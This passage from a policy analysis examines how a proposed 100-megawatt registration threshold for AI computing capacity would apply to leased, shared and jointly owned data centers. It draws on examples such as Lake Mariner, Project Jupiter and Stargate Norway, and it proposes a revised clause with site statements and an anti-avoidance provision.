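Fluidstack would reach the threshold at Lake Mariner alone if officials added its leases together. It signed three ten-year leases there in August 2025, totaling more than 360 megawatts, according to Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025). A rule that applied the threshold to each lease would encourage tenants to sign more, smaller leases.

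Leaving out both tenants in pattern 4 is reasonable, since neither has 100 megawatts. But under the first draft, nobody would report the 120-megawatt building to the government. If one tenant later took over the other's space, or the two began training a model together, officials might not know where to look.

### Who should file for a shared data center

The landowner is usually the worst choice to bear the duty to register. Doña Ana County holds title to Project Jupiter's land, so a duty on landowners would make the county register as a holder of AI computing capacity. The merger rules don't treat a county as a parent company, because the definition of an entity in the version on the FTC's website generally excludes states and their political subdivisions.

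The operator and the tenants know different things about the building, so it makes sense to ask each for a different filing. Each tenant would add up the megawatts of its own machines at all its sites and register if the total reached 100. The operator would file a short site statement with the address, the total capacity, and each customer's name and share.

The tenant may not be the final user. At Project Jupiter, BorderPlex and STACK Infrastructure are the developers, Oracle will lease the campus for 18 years, and OpenAI will be the primary client, according to the Albuquerque Journal. Converge Digest's *STACK Infrastructure to Power Stargate AI Data Center Campus in New Mexico* reported that Blue Owl Capital is an investor.

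Oracle does more than rent space. In its *New Mexico Environment Department Letter* (2026), the company described how it would cool the racks and promised to pay all the project's energy costs. If Oracle owns the machines and OpenAI decides what most of them compute, both companies would have to register under the first draft. Blue Owl's investment would require it to register only if the investment gave it control of a company that owned or used the machines.

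It is less clear who should file Jupiter's site statement. STACK Infrastructure (2025) describes itself as a developer and operator of data centers, but Oracle may run much of the equipment on this campus. The rule could define the operator as the company that decides how much electricity each customer may draw. If several companies shared that authority, they could choose one to file, and all of them would be responsible if none did.

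### One AI company with several landlords

Counting by parent fails most clearly in pattern 5. Each landlord owns 40 megawatts and the AI company owns none, so nobody reaches the threshold, even though the AI company can use 120 megawatts. If it brought its own chips to the same three buildings, counting by parent would give it 120 megawatts, although it could train a model of the same size either way.

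OpenAI's plans with Oracle and SoftBank spread computing across states on a much larger scale. In September 2025 the companies named five new sites, including one in Doña Ana County, according to KVIA, an El Paso television station. Two of the others were in Texas, one in Ohio, and one at an undisclosed location in the Midwest. If each site had a different landlord, a register organized only by landlord would have five entries with nothing to show that they served the same developer.

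The first draft gives the right result in pattern 5, but officials would have to rely on the AI company to report itself. Site statements would not help if their threshold were also 100 megawatts, because each building has only 40. A lower threshold, such as 20 megawatts (also for illustration), would let officials add up the three leases under the customer's name.

The words "has or shares the power to direct" could also cover too many parties. Google guaranteed $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations at Lake Mariner. Suppose such a guarantee let the guarantor take over the space within 60 days if the tenant stopped paying. Under item 4, the guarantor might have to count all 380 megawatts even while the tenant was paying rent and using the machines itself.

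The SEC's *Determination of beneficial owner*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, has an exception that would solve this. A lender that holds shares as security in the ordinary course of business becomes their beneficial owner only after it has taken the formal steps to declare a default and decided to use its power to vote or sell them. The exception applies only if the loan agreement is genuine and was not made to influence control of the company. The draft rule could similarly count machines as a lender's or guarantor's only when that party takes over the right to use them.

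Another SEC exception could apply to operators. A stock exchange member holding a customer's shares is not the beneficial owner of those shares merely because exchange rules let it vote them on routine matters without instructions. A company that pauses a customer's computing job to repair a server has a similarly limited power and shouldn't have to count the customer's machines for that reason.

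Item 4 also needs to distinguish a right to expand from capacity that is nearly ready. One of Fluidstack's three leases came from an expansion option. A developer may be able to exercise such an option tomorrow but have to wait a year for the building. The clause should count the new capacity only if the machines could be running for that developer within 60 days.

### One site with two owners

The site in pattern 6 counts under all four tests, but the tests lead to different filings. Under the air tests, the joint company runs a single 120-megawatt source and would file for it, even though neither owner can dictate to the other.

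Under the merger test, both owners are ultimate parents and each counts the whole site, so a 120-megawatt site would add 240 megawatts to the register.

Each owner should still compare the full 120 megawatts with the threshold, because counting only half for each would put both at 60 and leave the site unregistered. Letting the owners file jointly would keep the site from appearing twice in the register. Investors may prefer the divided figure, and TeraWulf seems to count only its own share of Abernathy, a Texas campus that it owns jointly with Fluidstack. It gives a total of 522 megawatts for Abernathy and Lake Mariner. Lake Mariner's two tenants account for 440 of that, and the other 82 are about half of Abernathy's 168.

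Abernathy also shows how sharp the 50 percent line is. TeraWulf has 50.1 percent of the venture's contracted revenue and describes the venture as majority owned. If ownership is split the same way, and Fluidstack has no right to half the profits, assets or board seats, counting by parent gives TeraWulf all 168 megawatts and Fluidstack none. If Fluidstack owned a tenth of a percentage point more, it would have to count the whole site.

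The campus will serve a frontier AI developer that Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Joint Venture With TeraWulf* (2025) does not name. Counting by parent would miss this developer too. The right-of-use test would include the developer if it directs the work, and would also include Fluidstack if Fluidstack shares that power. The avoidance clause should not matter here, because the 49.9 percent stake does not disguise a 50 percent one.

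At Stargate Norway, near Narvik, owning, operating and using the site were separate roles. Under the July 2025 plan, the cloud company Nscale would design and build the 230-megawatt site, and a 50/50 joint venture between Nscale and the Norwegian investment company Aker was expected to own it. OpenAI would be an early customer.

The planned customer soon changed. In April 2026 Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 more Nvidia chips there, adding to an earlier $6.2 billion commitment. OpenAI had discussed taking capacity at the campus but reached no agreement with Nscale, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). The Energy Mag's *Nscale, Nordkraft Form Venture to Run Narvik AI Data Center* (2026) reported that in July Nscale and the energy group Nordkraft formed a separate company to operate the data center, owned 51 percent by Nscale and 49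 percent by Nordkraft.

A rule like the first draft, applied to the ownership planned in 2025, would have required Aker to register for 230 megawatts even if customers decided everything the machines computed. This looks too broad for a register of who can train AI models. An owner that gives one customer exclusive use of some machines for a year or more could leave those machines out of its total, since the customer must count them. The operator's site statement would still name the owner. The change from OpenAI to Microsoft shows why registrants and operators should report new users promptly, even if the building stays the same.

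### The revised clause

The second version changes the draft as follows:

1. Control: The definitions of a person and control stay the same. The ultimate parent files or authorizes a company in its group to file. Joint owners may file together for a shared site, but each counts its full capacity.
2. Distance: A person must add together its machines at every site with at least 1 megawatt of computing capacity, however far apart the sites are.
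3. Use: A person counts the machines it owns and those whose work it has or shares the power to direct, under any number of contracts. It may leave out machines that it has given one unrelated customer exclusive use of for at least a year. Lenders and guarantors count machines only after taking over the right to use them. Maintenance and routine scheduling for a customer do not count as directing the work.
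4. Joint training: Persons who agree to train a model on their combined machines count as one person.
5. Time: The total includes machines that an existing right would allow the person to have running for it within 60 days.
6. Avoidance: If a person makes an arrangement to avoid registering but in substance has at least 100 megawatts, officials may ignore the arrangement.
7. Site statement: The operator of any site with at least 20 megawatts reports its address, owners and capacity, and the name and share of each customer with at least 1 megawatt. The operator is whoever decides how much electricity each customer may draw.
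8. Changes: Registrants and operators report a new owner, operator or major customer within 30 days.

The joint training item covers the exception in pattern 4. It borrows from an older version of the SEC's group rule (*Acquisition of securities*, Code of Federal Regulations), which applied when people "agree to act together". Two tenants that only share a building would stay separate.

The avoidance item now covers substance as well as purpose, as the merger rules do. A developer that rented only 95 megawatts would have nothing to register. If it also paid another company to rent 10 more megawatts and run the developer's jobs on them, officials could count all 105 megawatts.

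With these changes, the filings for the six patterns would be:

| Pattern | Who registers | Who files a site statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2. Two sites under one parent, at either distance | The parent, for 120 MW | The operator of each site |
| 3. Six sites in six states | The parent, for 120 MW | The operator of each site |
| 4. Shared data center | Neither tenant, unless it has at least 40 MW elsewhere or they train a model together | The landlord, if it allocates the power |
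| 5. Three landlords | The AI company, for 120 MW | Each landlord, if it allocates the power |
| 6. Two equal owners | Both owners, who may file jointly | The joint company, if it allocates the power |

If the joint company in pattern 6 leased the whole site to one unrelated customer for ten years, that customer would register instead of the owners. If the company rented the machines by the hour to many customers, the owners would still register, because no customer would have exclusive use.

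An AI company that rented 19 megawatts from each of six landlords, for a total of 114, would have to register. But each landlord would have to file a site statement only if its building had at least 20 megawatts in all. Lowering that threshold would make such an arrangement harder to hide, but would require more small operators to file.

Foreign sites would be harder to check. A government could require its own AI companies to count machines they rent at Narvik, but it might have no power to make the Norwegian operator file a site statement. Without that power, it would need Norway's help or the AI company's rental contracts.
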